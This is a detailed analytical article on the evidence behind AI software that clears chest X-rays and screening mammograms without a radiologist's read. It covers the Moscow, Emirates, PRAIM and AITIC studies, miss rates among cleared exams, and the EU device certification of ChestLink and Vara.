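The Moscow team reports the sensitivity setting as 1.0 with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.0, but no finite sample can justify an interval of zero width. The 2023 study shows how such an interval can arise.

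Vasilev, Tyrov and colleagues tested one unnamed program, which scored each exam for the probability of disease. At a threshold of 34, it missed 64 of the 670 abnormal exams, a sensitivity of 90.4%. They then looked for the highest threshold that missed none of the 21 abnormal exams in the subset of 1,000. At that threshold, 49, the program cleared 77.4% of the normal exams.

Catching 21 out of 21 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 87%. The researchers calculated their interval by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the existing data and measures how much the result varies. Because the data contained no misses, every resample gave a sensitivity of 100%.

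The choice of 49 is also odd, because a higher threshold is less cautious. If both thresholds use the same scale, as they seem to, the "100% sensitive" setting would have missed at least the same 64 exams in the full dataset. Some of those 64 may have been false alarms by the radiologists, but the researchers did not show that they all were.

The thresholds in the 2024 study may come from a larger sample, but the later misses show that the software did worse on new exams than in calibration. *PhthisisBioMed Artificial Medical Intelligence* reports that PhthisisBioMed's program had a mean sensitivity of 97.5% in clinical trials on 1,536 images.

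### What the software missed

In 2025 two radiologists with more than ten years' experience went back over all 411 missed exams, this time with the patients' medical records and earlier images. The table combines their results with those of the second AI program the centre tried on the same exams.

| Missed finding | Exams | Useful information in records or earlier images | Caught by a second AI |
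|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltrate or consolidation | 188 | 180 | 51 |
| Focal opacity | 78 | 16 | 11 |
| Other significant finding | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| Clinically insignificant finding | 121 | 6 | 56 |
| Total | 411 | 204 | 130 |

An infiltrate, like consolidation, is most often a sign of pneumonia. Most of the missed infiltrates were low in the lungs, where the image is less transparent and blood vessels overlap. A focal opacity is a small, distinct shadow that may be a tumour, tuberculosis or a scar. Twelve of the 78 focal opacities were larger than 10 mm.

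The other 24 significant findings were nine cases of a widened central chest, five of fluid around a lung, three broken bones, three partly collapsed lungs, two cases of shadows scattered through the lungs and two cavities. The insignificant findings included 76 healed fractures, 44 calcifications and one enlarged heart.

Some of the missed abnormalities were large. A 28-year-old man had gone to his doctor with a fever and a cough that brought up phlegm, and the doctor had heard crackles low in his right lung. The X-ray showed a shadow 103 mm across in the same place, but the software reported nothing.

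Of the 188 patients with a missed infiltrate, 161 had signs of an acute respiratory illness in their records. Another 19 were having a repeat X-ray during or after treatment for a known infiltrate. Bazhin and colleagues conclude that doctors should have sent both groups for a diagnostic X-ray, which a radiologist would read, instead of a preventive one.

More than half of the significant misses in Moscow were in people who were visibly ill, which weakens the argument that clinical history matters little in preventive exams. Excluding the 161 patients and the 19 under treatment would have left 110 significant misses, or about 1 in 2,900 cleared exams. A clinic could exclude such people by checking why the doctor requested the X-ray before the software analyses the image.

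Earlier images could have helped in a different way, because in nine of the 19 repeat exams the software had correctly marked the infiltrate on the first exam. One 27-year-old man had a shadow 124 mm across. Nine days later it had shrunk to 61 mm, and the software cleared him. A program that kept its earlier result could have referred him on that result alone.

Altogether, the researchers found useful information for 198 of the 290 significant misses, or 68.3%. (The paper also gives 68.6%, probably because its table counts one patient with a large opacity twice.) They say a combination of measures could reduce significant misses by that much. This is an upper limit, because it assumes the extra information would have changed the result every time, and because the two radiologists who judged whether the information was useful already knew each exam was a miss.

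The analysis also covered only the cases that the software missed. Many of the roughly 315,000 people whom it cleared correctly may also have had a recent cough in their records. If so, a program that treated a cough as a reason for referral would send many more healthy people to a radiologist. Checking the records of a random sample of the correctly cleared people would show how common a recent cough was among them.

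Patients' earlier records helped least with focal opacities, the findings most likely to be cancer. The records held useful information on only 16 of the 78, and 14 of those were visible on earlier images. One was a 15 mm shadow in a 38-year-old woman's right lung that had measured 13 mm on a CT scan four years earlier. The study doesn't report how many of the 78 patients had cancer or tuberculosis, so the harm from these misses is unknown.

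### Adding a second AI reader

Double reading is standard in breast screening, and the Moscow team proposed an automated version for chest X-rays. Two programs analyse each exam, which counts as normal only if both classify it as normal. In October 2024 Bazhin and colleagues tried this on the 411 missed exams by running each one through a program other than the one that had missed it.

The second program caught 130 of them, or 31.6%. It caught 46% of the insignificant findings but only 25.5% of the significant ones (74 of 290) and 14% of the focal opacities.

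If the programs made independent mistakes, a second program with 95% sensitivity would have caught about 275 of the 290. Instead, when one program misreads an exam, another is likely to misread it too, probably because both have difficulty detecting the same faint or hidden shadows.

The choice of product also matters a great deal. The paper identifies the products only by number. Product 3 caught 130 of the 358 exams that the other two had missed, while product 2 caught none of the 53 that product 3 had missed. For technical reasons, the team did not try product 1 as a second reader. All of the improvement therefore came from product 3, and a city that chose product 2 as its second reader might have paid for no improvement.

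According to the paper, double reading would lower the share of all exams with a missed abnormality from 0.071% to 0.052%. This calculation assumes that double reading would catch the abnormality in 112 of these exams instead of 130, and the paper doesn't explain why. With 130, the share would fall to 0.049%.

A second program also refers some exams that the first had correctly cleared. The team estimates that sorting efficiency could fall by 15% to 20%. If that means 15% to 20% fewer cleared exams, radiologists would have to read another 47,000 to 63,000 exams to find 74 significant abnormalities, or one in every 640 to 850. They would have found between 44 and 58 by reading the same number of cleared exams chosen at random, so the second program does only a little better than chance.

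The miss rate among cleared exams would hardly change either, going from 1 in 1,090 to between 1 in 1,170 and 1 in 1,240, because the number of cleared exams would fall along with the number of misses. All of this depends on a rough estimate of how many normal exams the second program would refer, because the team ran it only on exams that the first had missed. Running both programs on a few thousand correctly cleared exams would provide a measured rate.

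Two programs also cost more than one. At the prices in the 2023 study, a radiologist's report on a fluorography cost 190 roubles and an AI analysis about 40. The city pays for the AI analysis of every exam but saves the radiologist's fee only on exams the AI clears, so one program breaks even if it clears 21% of exams (40 ÷ 190). Two programs would need to clear 42%, and double reading would clear about 44% to 47%.

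The 2026 review estimates more favourable savings of 43.7% with one program and 40.4% with two. The 40.4% figure probably leaves out the additional exams that radiologists would have to read. Two programs together clear 8 to 11 percentage points fewer exams than one, which should reduce the saving to 36% at most, even if the second program were free.

The review also says that double reading is "expected to completely mitigate clinically significant errors". In the team's own experiment, however, the second AI caught 74 of the 290 errors. Checking the reason for the exam would have dealt with 180 without a second program.

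### Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates

In the review's largest study, AlJasmi and colleagues (2024) evaluated Qure.ai's qXR on 1,309,443 chest X-rays from visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates. By the review's figures, qXR called 936,252 of them (71.5%) normal. It missed 749 of the 19,632 abnormal exams, a sensitivity of 96.2%, so about 1 in 1,250 of the exams it called normal was abnormal.

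The reviewers calculated these counts from published percentages and rate the study's risk of bias as high. The counts are consistent with each other, however, and they include a figure missing from Moscow's results, the share of flagged exams that were normal. About 1.5% of the applicants had an abnormal X-ray, so 95% of the exams that qXR flagged were normal. A screening programme should expect this when disease is rare and the threshold is cautious.

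The Emirates study's miss rate is close to Moscow's, but the two programmes may not have counted the same findings. A Korean health-screening study by Yoo and colleagues (2022) had a slightly higher sensitivity than the Emirates study, 97.2%, but a much higher miss rate, about 1 in 140 cleared exams, mainly because 11% of its exams counted as abnormal. Miss rates around 1 in 1,000 therefore don't hold for every group of people without symptoms.

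The Emirates results also don't show that visa applicants' X-rays go unread. The review gives radiologists' reports as its reference standard, so radiologists had reported on the exams. The study measures how the software would have performed alone.

### Ruling out tuberculosis alone

Tuberculosis screening has gone further in replacing human readers. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised that software may replace human readers of digital chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

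The software gives each X-ray a score for tuberculosis. Only people who score above a threshold go on to a laboratory test, usually of sputum. A low score therefore means that tuberculosis is unlikely enough to skip the test, but it does not rule out a tumour or an abnormality of the heart or ribs.

Reporting a chest X-ray as normal means ruling out signs of any disease, not just tuberculosis. Vasilev, Tyrov and colleagues cite Russian studies in which fluorography found signs of tuberculosis in 0.07% to 0.76% of people and signs of any disease in 10.1% to 18.4%. At the upper figures, about 760 of every 100,000 people would have signs of tuberculosis and another 17,640 would have signs of something else. A tuberculosis program could correctly rule out tuberculosis in all 17,640, but a normal report on any of them would be wrong.

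The two tasks also differ in how researchers can check the answer. A laboratory can test a patient's sputum for the tuberculosis bacterium, so a developer can set the threshold using a result that does not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. No such test can confirm that a chest is normal, so researchers must rely on radiologists' readings or on following up patients.

Many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists, so without software some X-rays would wait a long time for a reader or never get one. In Moscow, by contrast, a radiologist was already reading every exam, so patients are worse off whenever the software misses a finding the radiologist would have caught. WHO's advice therefore lends little support to letting software report normal exams without a human read, even when the same company makes both kinds of software.

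## Screening mammograms: how many can go unread and which cancers are missed

Breast screening, like tuberculosis screening, looks for a single disease that a laboratory can confirm. The reader of a screening mammogram decides whether the woman might have breast cancer and should come back for more tests, while the reader of a chest X-ray has to consider dozens of findings, many of them harmless. If a later biopsy shows breast cancer, the mammogram finding was clearly relevant.

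Programmes in Germany and Norway find about 6 cancers per 1,000 women screened. With double reading, every exam that software clears saves two readings.

Confirming that a mammogram was truly normal takes much longer, because women with normal results don't have biopsies. If one of them does have cancer, it may be found as an interval cancer or at the next round, two or three years later.

Exams that the AI clears can include cancers that radiologists found, called screen-detected cancers, and cancers that they missed, called interval cancers if they are diagnosed before the next screening. If radiologists stopped reading these exams, the programme would miss the screen-detected cancers in addition to the interval cancers it already misses.

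### How a tiny miss rate can mean a tenth of the cancers

Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, analysed 9,581 mammograms from Malmö, Sweden, in which two readers had found 68 cancers. They used Transpara, a program from ScreenPoint Medical that gives each exam a score from 1 to 10. The company calibrates the program so that about a tenth of screening exams get each score.

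If the software cleared every exam with a score of 5 or less, it would clear 5,082 exams, or 53%. Seven of them showed cancer. The miss rate among cleared exams is 0.14%, or 1 in 726, which sounds negligible. But seven is 10.3% of the 68 cancers. The two figures are linked:

share of cancers lost = miss rate among cleared exams × clearance rate ÷ share of exams with cancer

In Malmö, that is 0.14% × 53% ÷ 0.71%, or about 10%. The gap arises because only 7 exams in 1,000 contain a cancer, so a miss rate of 1 or 2 per 1,000 is a large fraction of the cancers present.

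A vendor's statement that 99.9% of cleared exams are normal is weak evidence of safety, because more than 99% would be normal even if exams were cleared at random. A woman with a cleared exam might reasonably care most about her own risk, which in Malmö was a fifth of the average. Because screening is meant to find cancers, the people running a programme also need to know what share of them it would miss by leaving cleared exams unread.

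### Simulations on stored mammograms

Between 2019 and 2022, six research groups estimated what would happen if no one read the lowest-scoring mammograms. They ran software on stored exams, all of which a person had already read, and relabelled the low-scoring ones as normal.

Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, used about 2,650 exams from nine earlier studies involving 101 radiologists. Clearing exams with scores of 1 to 5 reduced the workload by 47% and missed 7% of the cancers. Clearing only those with scores of 1 and 2 reduced it by 17% and missed 1%.

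These exams did not represent a screening programme well. A quarter of them showed cancer, about half came from ordinary clinical practice, and doctors had found some of the cancers by touch or ultrasound. The 47% seems to be the share of normal exams that the software cleared, since it cleared far fewer of the others. In real screening, the share of all exams cleared would be about the same, because nearly all exams are normal. The study did not follow women for interval cancers.

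The researchers also found that the radiologists' average AUC hardly changed, because the relabelling removed false alarms along with cancers. A programme would still lose 7% of its cancers, which again shows the problem with judging rule-out by an average over all thresholds.

Yala, Schuster and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms*, used a more realistic sample of 223,109 consecutive American mammograms from 66,661 women. They linked it to a tumour registry, which can reveal cancers the radiologists missed. Fan and colleagues took their trade-off between false alarms and cancers from this study, in which the AI cleared 19.3% of the test exams and missed about one of the 173 cancers radiologists had detected. The radiologists had missed about 18 others. The study's criterion for success was loose, because it allowed sensitivity to fall by up to 5 percentage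 points, equivalent to missing nine more of the 191 cancers.

*Effect of artificial intelligence-based triaging of breast cancer screening mammograms* (Dembrower, Wåhlin and Liu, 2020) reported a much higher clearance rate. The sample was 547 women with breast cancer and 6,817 healthy women, weighted to match the proportions in a screening population. If 60% of exams had gone unread, none of the 347 screen-detected cancers would have been missed. At 70%, one would have been missed (0.3%), and at 80%, nine (2.6%). Because these counts are small, the upper confidence limit at 70% is 4.3%.

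The other 200 women had interval cancers, and the researchers used them to test the highest scores. Among women whom radiologists had called healthy, the 5% with the highest scores included 53 of these 200. A programme could use the time it saves on the lowest scores to offer that 5% an extra, more sensitive exam. It is an assumption that the exam would have found all 53 cancers.

In *An artificial intelligence-based mammography screening protocol* (2022), Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated screening in which software cleared normal exams without a radiologist and recalled women directly if their exams were suspicious, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. Radiologists would have read only the exams in between. They would have had 71,585 fewer of the 114,421 exams to read (62.6%), and there would have been 529 fewer false alarms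 than the original 2,107.

Sensitivity was 69.7% with the software and 70.8% with radiologists, according to Hospital Healthcare. Figures this low suggest that the researchers counted interval cancers, which most of the other simulations left out. The difference of 1.1 percentage points doesn't show how many cancers were in the exams that the software cleared, because cancers that it recalled on its own could have offset some of those it missed.

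Vara's own simulation has the same complication. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) drew on 1,193,197 German exams. It tested the software at two sites not used in training, with 2,793 screen-detected cancers and 80,058 normal exams. At the main setting, the software correctly cleared 63.0%. With its help, a single radiologist's sensitivity rose from 87.2% to 89.8%.

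That rise came from the safety net, the software's alert on highly suspicious exams. The "normal" threshold was set to refer 97% of cancers, so clearing exams should have missed about 3%. The safety net recovered more cancers than that, but only compared with a single reader. Leibig and colleagues defined the cancers found by double reading as 100%, so a second human reader would already have caught every cancer the safety net recovered. They also excluded interval cancers and counted normal exams only if the woman had a normal follow-up.

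### How the threshold changes the losses

Four of the groups reported more than one threshold, and the table gives the strictest and loosest discussed here. Losses are a share of screen-detected cancers, except that Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues also counted cancers from ordinary clinical practice. For Leibig and colleagues, the losses are the targets they set on a separate sample.

| Study | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
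|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues | 17% cleared, 1% of cancers lost | 47% cleared, 7% lost |
| Dembrower and colleagues | 60% cleared, none lost | 80% cleared, 2.6% lost |
| Lång and colleagues | 19% cleared, none lost | 53% cleared, 10.3% lost |
| Leibig and colleagues | 44.5% cleared, about 1% lost | 73.8% cleared, about 5% lost |

In Malmö, clearing exams with scores of 1 and 2 missed no cancers. Adding score 3 missed two, adding score 4 missed another two, and adding score 5 missed three more. Among exams with a score of 5, 1 in 363 had cancer. That rate is only about two and a half times lower than the average for all exams, so at that score the software is no longer picking out clearly normal exams.

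No cancers were found among mammograms with scores of 1 or 2, which is reassuring, but the sample had only 68 cancers. The result is still compatible with missing up to about 4% of cancers if those mammograms go unread.

In the German data, too, more cancers were missed per additional exam cleared as the threshold loosened. Lowering the target from 98% to 97% cleared another 10% of all exams but missed another 1% of cancers. Lowering it from 97% to 95% cleared another 11% of exams but missed another 2% of cancers.

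Differences between the studies are probably due as much to the software as to the threshold. Lång and Rodriguez-Ruiz used an old version of Transpara, 1.4.0. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two later versions, 1.7 and 2.1, on 117,709 exams. The AUC rose from 0.949 to 0.976 for screen-detected cancers, but only from 0.908 to 0.928 with interval cancers included. Newer software seems to be getting better mainly at recognising cancers that radiologists already find.

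Results in live use can also differ from results on stored exams. When researchers ran Google's software at 12 British sites, the scores had shifted enough that they needed to reset the threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Some exams are also outside what the software is meant to read. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) found that another product, used in Aberdeen, could not process 1,260 of 12,149 exams, about 10%. At that rate, a product that clears 60% of the exams it can read would clear 54% of all exams.

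### Which cancers get low scores

Lång and colleagues asked three breast radiologists to look again at the seven Malmö cancers with scores of 5 or less. Three were tubular cancers no larger than 7 mm. Tubular cancers grow slowly and have an excellent prognosis, so some of these might never have harmed the woman, and missing them may have mattered little. Three others were 20 mm across, and one of the seven was of the most aggressive grade.

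Six of the seven missed cancers were clearly visible, typically as a mass with spikes radiating from it, a classic sign of cancer. The researchers could not explain why the software had missed them. Six of the seven women had dense breasts, which can hide a tumour because dense tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram. The software did better with calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that often mark cancer still confined to the milk ducts. It gave a score of 6 or higher to every cancer that showed mainly as calcifications.

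Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues had reached the more reassuring conclusion that radiologists also miss the cancers that software misses. One of their nine cancers with a score of 1 or 2 was missed by all six radiologists who read the mammogram. The two findings are compatible because the samples differed. The earlier one included cancers that doctors had found without a mammogram, some of which may not have been visible on one, while the Malmö sample contained only cancers found by screening. A programme considering rule-out should look at cancers its own readers find, since those are the ones it could begin to miss.

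### What interval cancers add

Counting only screen-detected cancers assumes that two radiologists found every cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* covers exams from Norway's programme between 2004 and 2021. Radiologists found 5,977 cancers at screening, and women later developed another 1,812 interval cancers, which such a count would leave out. The AI system may be Vara's, because its two scores, NT and SN, match Leibig and colleagues' abbreviations for normal triage and safety net.

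| Norwegian exams | Total | In the lowest-scoring 70% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers | 5,977 | 107 | 1.8% |
| Interval cancers | 1,812 | 625 | 34.5% |
| Both | 7,789 | 732 | 9.4% |

If the software had cleared the lowest-scoring 70% of exams, about 1 cleared exam in 6,650 would have contained a cancer that radiologists found. With interval cancers included, the figure rises to about 1 in 970. The second figure is more useful to a woman who wants to know how far she can trust a normal result.

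Radiologists had read the exams that preceded all 625 interval cancers and called them normal, so it would be unfair to blame rule-out for every one. Many of the tumours may have been invisible or may have grown after the exam. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, readers could have spotted an estimated 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. If that range applied here, between 125 and 190 of the 625 were visible, and both the radiologists and the software missed them. The true number is probably lower, since a low score suggests there was less to see.

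The 107 screen-detected cancers are the ones that radiologists found and the AI would have missed. Both radiologists had given 12 of them a suspicion score above 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, so at least those 12 would be hard to call borderline.

If nobody reads the cleared exams, screening will miss the cancers in them, and some will become interval cancers. The interval cancer rate would still be a weak test of whether rule-out is working, because the rise would be very hard to detect. Even if all 107 became interval cancers, Norway's rate would rise only from 1.78 to 1.89 per 1,000 women. A trial would need about 2.6 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

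Counting interval cancers only after cleared exams makes an increase easier to detect. Their rate would rise from 0.88 to 1.03 per 1,000, but the trial would still need about 660,000 cleared exams per group, which is too many for most programmes. A more practical approach would be to find each woman who develops an interval cancer after a cleared exam, mix her old mammogram with those of healthy women, and ask radiologists whether they would have recalled her.

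### What PRAIM can and can't show

Vara's main evidence from live screening is PRAIM, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In PRAIM, 119 radiologists read the mammograms of 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. After exclusions, the AI group had 260,739 women and the control group 201,079. The researchers report that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

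PRAIM tested AI as an aid to double reading. The software tagged some exams as normal and raised safety-net alerts on others, but two radiologists still read every exam. An exam counted in the AI group if at least one of the radiologists used Vara's viewer, and for 152,970 of the women, only one used it.

Radiologists also chose whether to use Vara's viewer for each exam, and they could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before choosing. Some read the exams tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which had functions that Vara's lacked at first, such as enlarging all four images at once. The AI group therefore had a larger share of easy exams, with 59.4% tagged normal compared with 53.3% in the other group.

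The researchers had not expected this and changed their analysis. They gave the most weight to exams that could have ended up in either group, based on the AI's tag and who the readers were. Before the weighting, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference comes from the weighting. The recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4 per 1,000, and the weighting reversed which group had the higher rate. The method is reasonable, and the researchers tested it with simulations and several alternative analyses. It still can't match random assignment, because it corrects only for influences they identified.

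For autonomous rule-out, the results for exams tagged normal are more informative than the headline result. The software tagged 262,055 exams (56.7%) as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, or about 1 in 5,800. Those 45 were 1.6% of all the cancers that screening found.

The two groups differ in a way that matters here:

| Exams tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
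| Exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers found by radiologists | 20 | 25 |
| Rate | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Share of the group's cancers | 1.2% | 2.1% |

If radiologists in the AI group had found cancers in tagged exams at the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. Some radiologists may have looked less carefully after seeing the tag. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomized, so chance or the choice of exams could also explain the gap. But the control group is probably the better guide to how many cancers would be missed if tagged exams went unread, which puts the share missed nearer 2% than 1%.

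When the researchers simulated leaving the tagged exams unread, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15.0% lower. The higher detection comes from the safety net and the AI-supported reading of the other exams. Leaving the tagged exams unread slightly reduces the gain, from 17.6% to 16.7%. The 20 cancers in the AI group account for all of that reduction, so the simulation is also affected by readers having seen the tag.

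The fall in recalls is a more direct benefit. Radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose exams the software had tagged normal, and 3,022 of them did not have cancer. Leaving these exams unread would have avoided 67 false alarms for each cancer missed. In Malmö the ratio was only 7 to 1 at the threshold that cleared half of the exams. Only 168 of the German women had a biopsy, so for most the benefit would have been avoiding extra imaging and worry.

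PRAIM therefore shows only that, at a threshold that tagged 57% of German exams as normal, double reading found very few cancers among those exams. It doesn't show how many cancers both the software and the readers missed, because follow-up for interval cancers was still to come. It also doesn't show how radiologists would behave if they read only the exams the software hadn't tagged as normal. They might become more alert, since cancer would be more than twice as common in their worklist, or they might recall more women than the simulation assumes.

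### The AITIC trial in Córdoba

AITIC, a trial in the Spanish city of Córdoba, comes closest to testing autonomous rule-out in live screening. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 took part between March 2022 and January 2024, and that each woman's exam went through two strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the exam without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara 1.7 cleared exams it scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

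The trial's registration on CenterWatch, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, was last updated while the trial was still recruiting and already includes the threshold, so the researchers did not choose it to make the results look better.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
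| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The software cleared 19,917 exams (63.6%). Standard reading found cancer in 11 of them, or about 1 in 1,800. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 1 in 3,600 and 1 in 1,000. The 11 cancers are 5.6% of all those that standard reading found, a considerably larger share than in PRAIM.

In AITIC, two radiologists also read every woman's exam under the standard strategy, so no one depended on the software alone. Their readings also allowed the researchers to find the 11 cancers. Although the trial was prospective, it shared a weakness with the simulations because it did not count cancers that both the software and the standard readers missed.

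The paired design also rules out comparing interval cancers between the strategies. When one strategy found a cancer, the woman went for treatment, so the cancer could not appear later as one the other strategy had missed. The researchers could still follow the women with cleared exams and count new cancers among them. At the Norwegian rate, they would find about 17, more than the 11 already known, though the software and the women differ.

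The AI strategy found more cancers because of the exams the software referred to radiologists, not the ones it left unread. Together, the two strategies found 252 cancers, of which standard reading found 198. The AI strategy missed 24 of those 198, 11 in exams the software cleared and 13 in exams that radiologists read with AI support. It also found the 54 that standard reading missed, all in referred exams. A programme that used the software only to support its readers, and kept reading the low-scoring exams, could have found the extra 54 without missing the 11.

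*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. The like-for-like comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy as a whole, but by a smaller margin. ScreenPoint also states that Transpara's current certificate does not cover autonomous use.

The AI strategy found 30 more cancers but also recalled about 220 more women. The recall rate rose by 14.8%, well beyond the 5% that the researchers had set as acceptable. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recall met the criterion, which can't be right given the 5% limit. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* explains that Córdoba's programme normally recalls a woman if either reader asks for it, with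 no discussion between them. In Germany, a consensus conference would have filtered out some of those recalls.

The AI strategy also found 10.1% more invasive cancers but 35% more cancers confined to the ducts. Some cancers confined to the ducts never become dangerous, so some of the extra detections may be overdiagnosis.

Nine of the 11 cancers in cleared exams were in women who had tomosynthesis, the three-dimensional exam. Based on the clearance rates Allegretto gives for each kind of exam, there was about 1 cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams and 1 per 5,400 cleared mammograms. ScreenPoint expects 1 cancer per 4,000 low-risk exams, according to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*. The mammogram rate was slightly lower than that and the tomosynthesis rate about four times as high, although the company's low-risk category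 may not match the trial's threshold exactly.

Eleven cancers are too few for a firm conclusion, but a split this uneven is unlikely to be pure chance. Tomosynthesis lets radiologists see tumours that overlapping tissue would hide on a flat image, so there may have been more faint cancers to miss. The software may also perform worse on these exams. The AI strategy did not find significantly more cancers than standard reading with tomosynthesis, so there was no clear gain to offset the missed cancers. Vara's certificate covers both kinds of exam, but a programme that uses tomosynthesis should ask for separate results for it.

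### One reader or none

A programme that now has two readers can drop one of them, rather than both, for low-risk exams, as the Swedish MASAI trial did. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in MASAI's AI group and 1.76 with standard double reading. The Capital Region of Denmark has used software since November 2021 to choose between one reader and two, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. Lång and colleagues had suggested this use in 2020 because they expected serious legal and ethical difficulties if software reading alone missed a cancer.

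In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues simulated screening in which a human read every exam and software replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that the exam was normal. At one setting, this would have reduced human reading by 37% and still found every cancer that routine screening had found.

The Córdoba results give a rough estimate of how many more cancers would be missed if cleared exams had no reader instead of one. In the standard strategy, 10 of the 11 cancers in cleared exams were spotted by only one of the two radiologists, according to ScreenPoint. A single reader would therefore have found about half of those 10, plus the one that both had spotted, or about six. Dropping that reader would save 19,917 readings and miss about one cancer for every 3,300 of them, whereas standard double reading in the trial found one for every 316 readings.

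German radiologists spent 39 seconds on the average exam tagged normal. At that rate, 3,300 readings take about 36 hours. The figure for Córdoba would be higher because tomosynthesis takes longer to read. Whether finding one cancer justifies a week of a radiologist's time depends on what else the radiologist would do with it. If women with suspicious results are waiting for a biopsy, the week may be better spent on them.

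The radiologist time that software could save is also limited. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Norway's 16 breast centres report that reading screening mammograms took about 9% of their radiologists' working days in 2024, from 5% at one centre to 21% at another. Even if software cleared 64% of exams, as it did in Córdoba, it would free less than 6% of those radiologists' time.

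## What regulators accepted as evidence, and where unread exams remain barred

Vara is certified to clear mammograms without a human read, but the largest study it cites tested a different use. Transpara's trial in Córdoba came closer to testing unread mammograms, but Transpara is not certified to clear them. This can happen because European law lets a manufacturer propose how much evidence its device needs, and a notified body then judges that evidence in confidence.

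### What a Class IIb certificate requires

ChestLink and Vara are certified in Class IIb, the second-highest of the four main risk classes in European device law. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, classifies diagnostic software by how much harm a wrong decision could do.

| Class | Harm that a wrong decision could cause | Clinical trial required | Public summary of the evidence |
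|---|---|---|---|
| IIa | Less serious harm | No | No |
| IIb | Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | No | No |
| III | Death or irreversible deterioration | Yes, with exceptions | Yes |

The manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays for the assessment. The notified body audits the company's quality system, which covers how the company designs, tests and updates its products and handles complaints. It also reviews the technical file of at least one representative product from each group of similar devices. The file describes the product's intended purpose, its known risks, the software tests and the plan for monitoring it after sale.

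The file also includes a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer uses data to argue that the device works as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The data can come from a trial, published studies or earlier use of the product. The manufacturer must justify the amount of evidence, and the notified body can reject the justification. A certificate lasts up to five years, with an audit at least once a year.

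Very little of the evidence that regulators accepted is public. A product's CE mark includes a four-digit number identifying the notified body that assessed it, but the clinical evaluation and the notified body's reasons for accepting it stay confidential. In the United States, the FDA publishes a summary of each device it clears through the 510(k) process, the usual route for radiology software. The American College of Radiology (2026), the main professional body for American radiologists, calls these summaries the public's primary source of information on how a device performs.

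The choice of Class IIb is debatable. A missed lung cancer can kill, which is a reason to choose Class III, although a normal X-ray is rarely a doctor's only chance to find the cancer. Neither Oxipit nor Vara has published its reasoning. Vara's earlier certificates were also in Class IIb, according to The Next Web, and covered uses in which a human read every exam. Removing the reader therefore did not move the product into a higher class, where a trial would normally have been required.

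### ChestLink: a year of pilots and a claim of no relevant errors

Oxipit did not name the notified body or the applicable law in its announcement, but the law was almost certainly the Medical Device Regulation. Since 26 May 2021, notified bodies have been able to issue new certificates only under that regulation, and *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink* (Fischer, 2022) reported the certificate on 12 April 2022. An earlier law could have applied only if Oxipit had kept the certificate quiet for almost a year.

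The evidence that the notified body accepted is unknown. Oxipit described more than a year of supervised pilots on over 500,000 X-rays, but did not say that these formed the clinical evaluation. It quoted its chief executive, Gediminas Peksys, as saying that a sensitivity of 99% had "translated to zero clinically relevant errors" at the pilot sites. The company did not say how many exams were cleared or define a relevant error. Trade reports such as AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* attribute the figures to the company and add no data.

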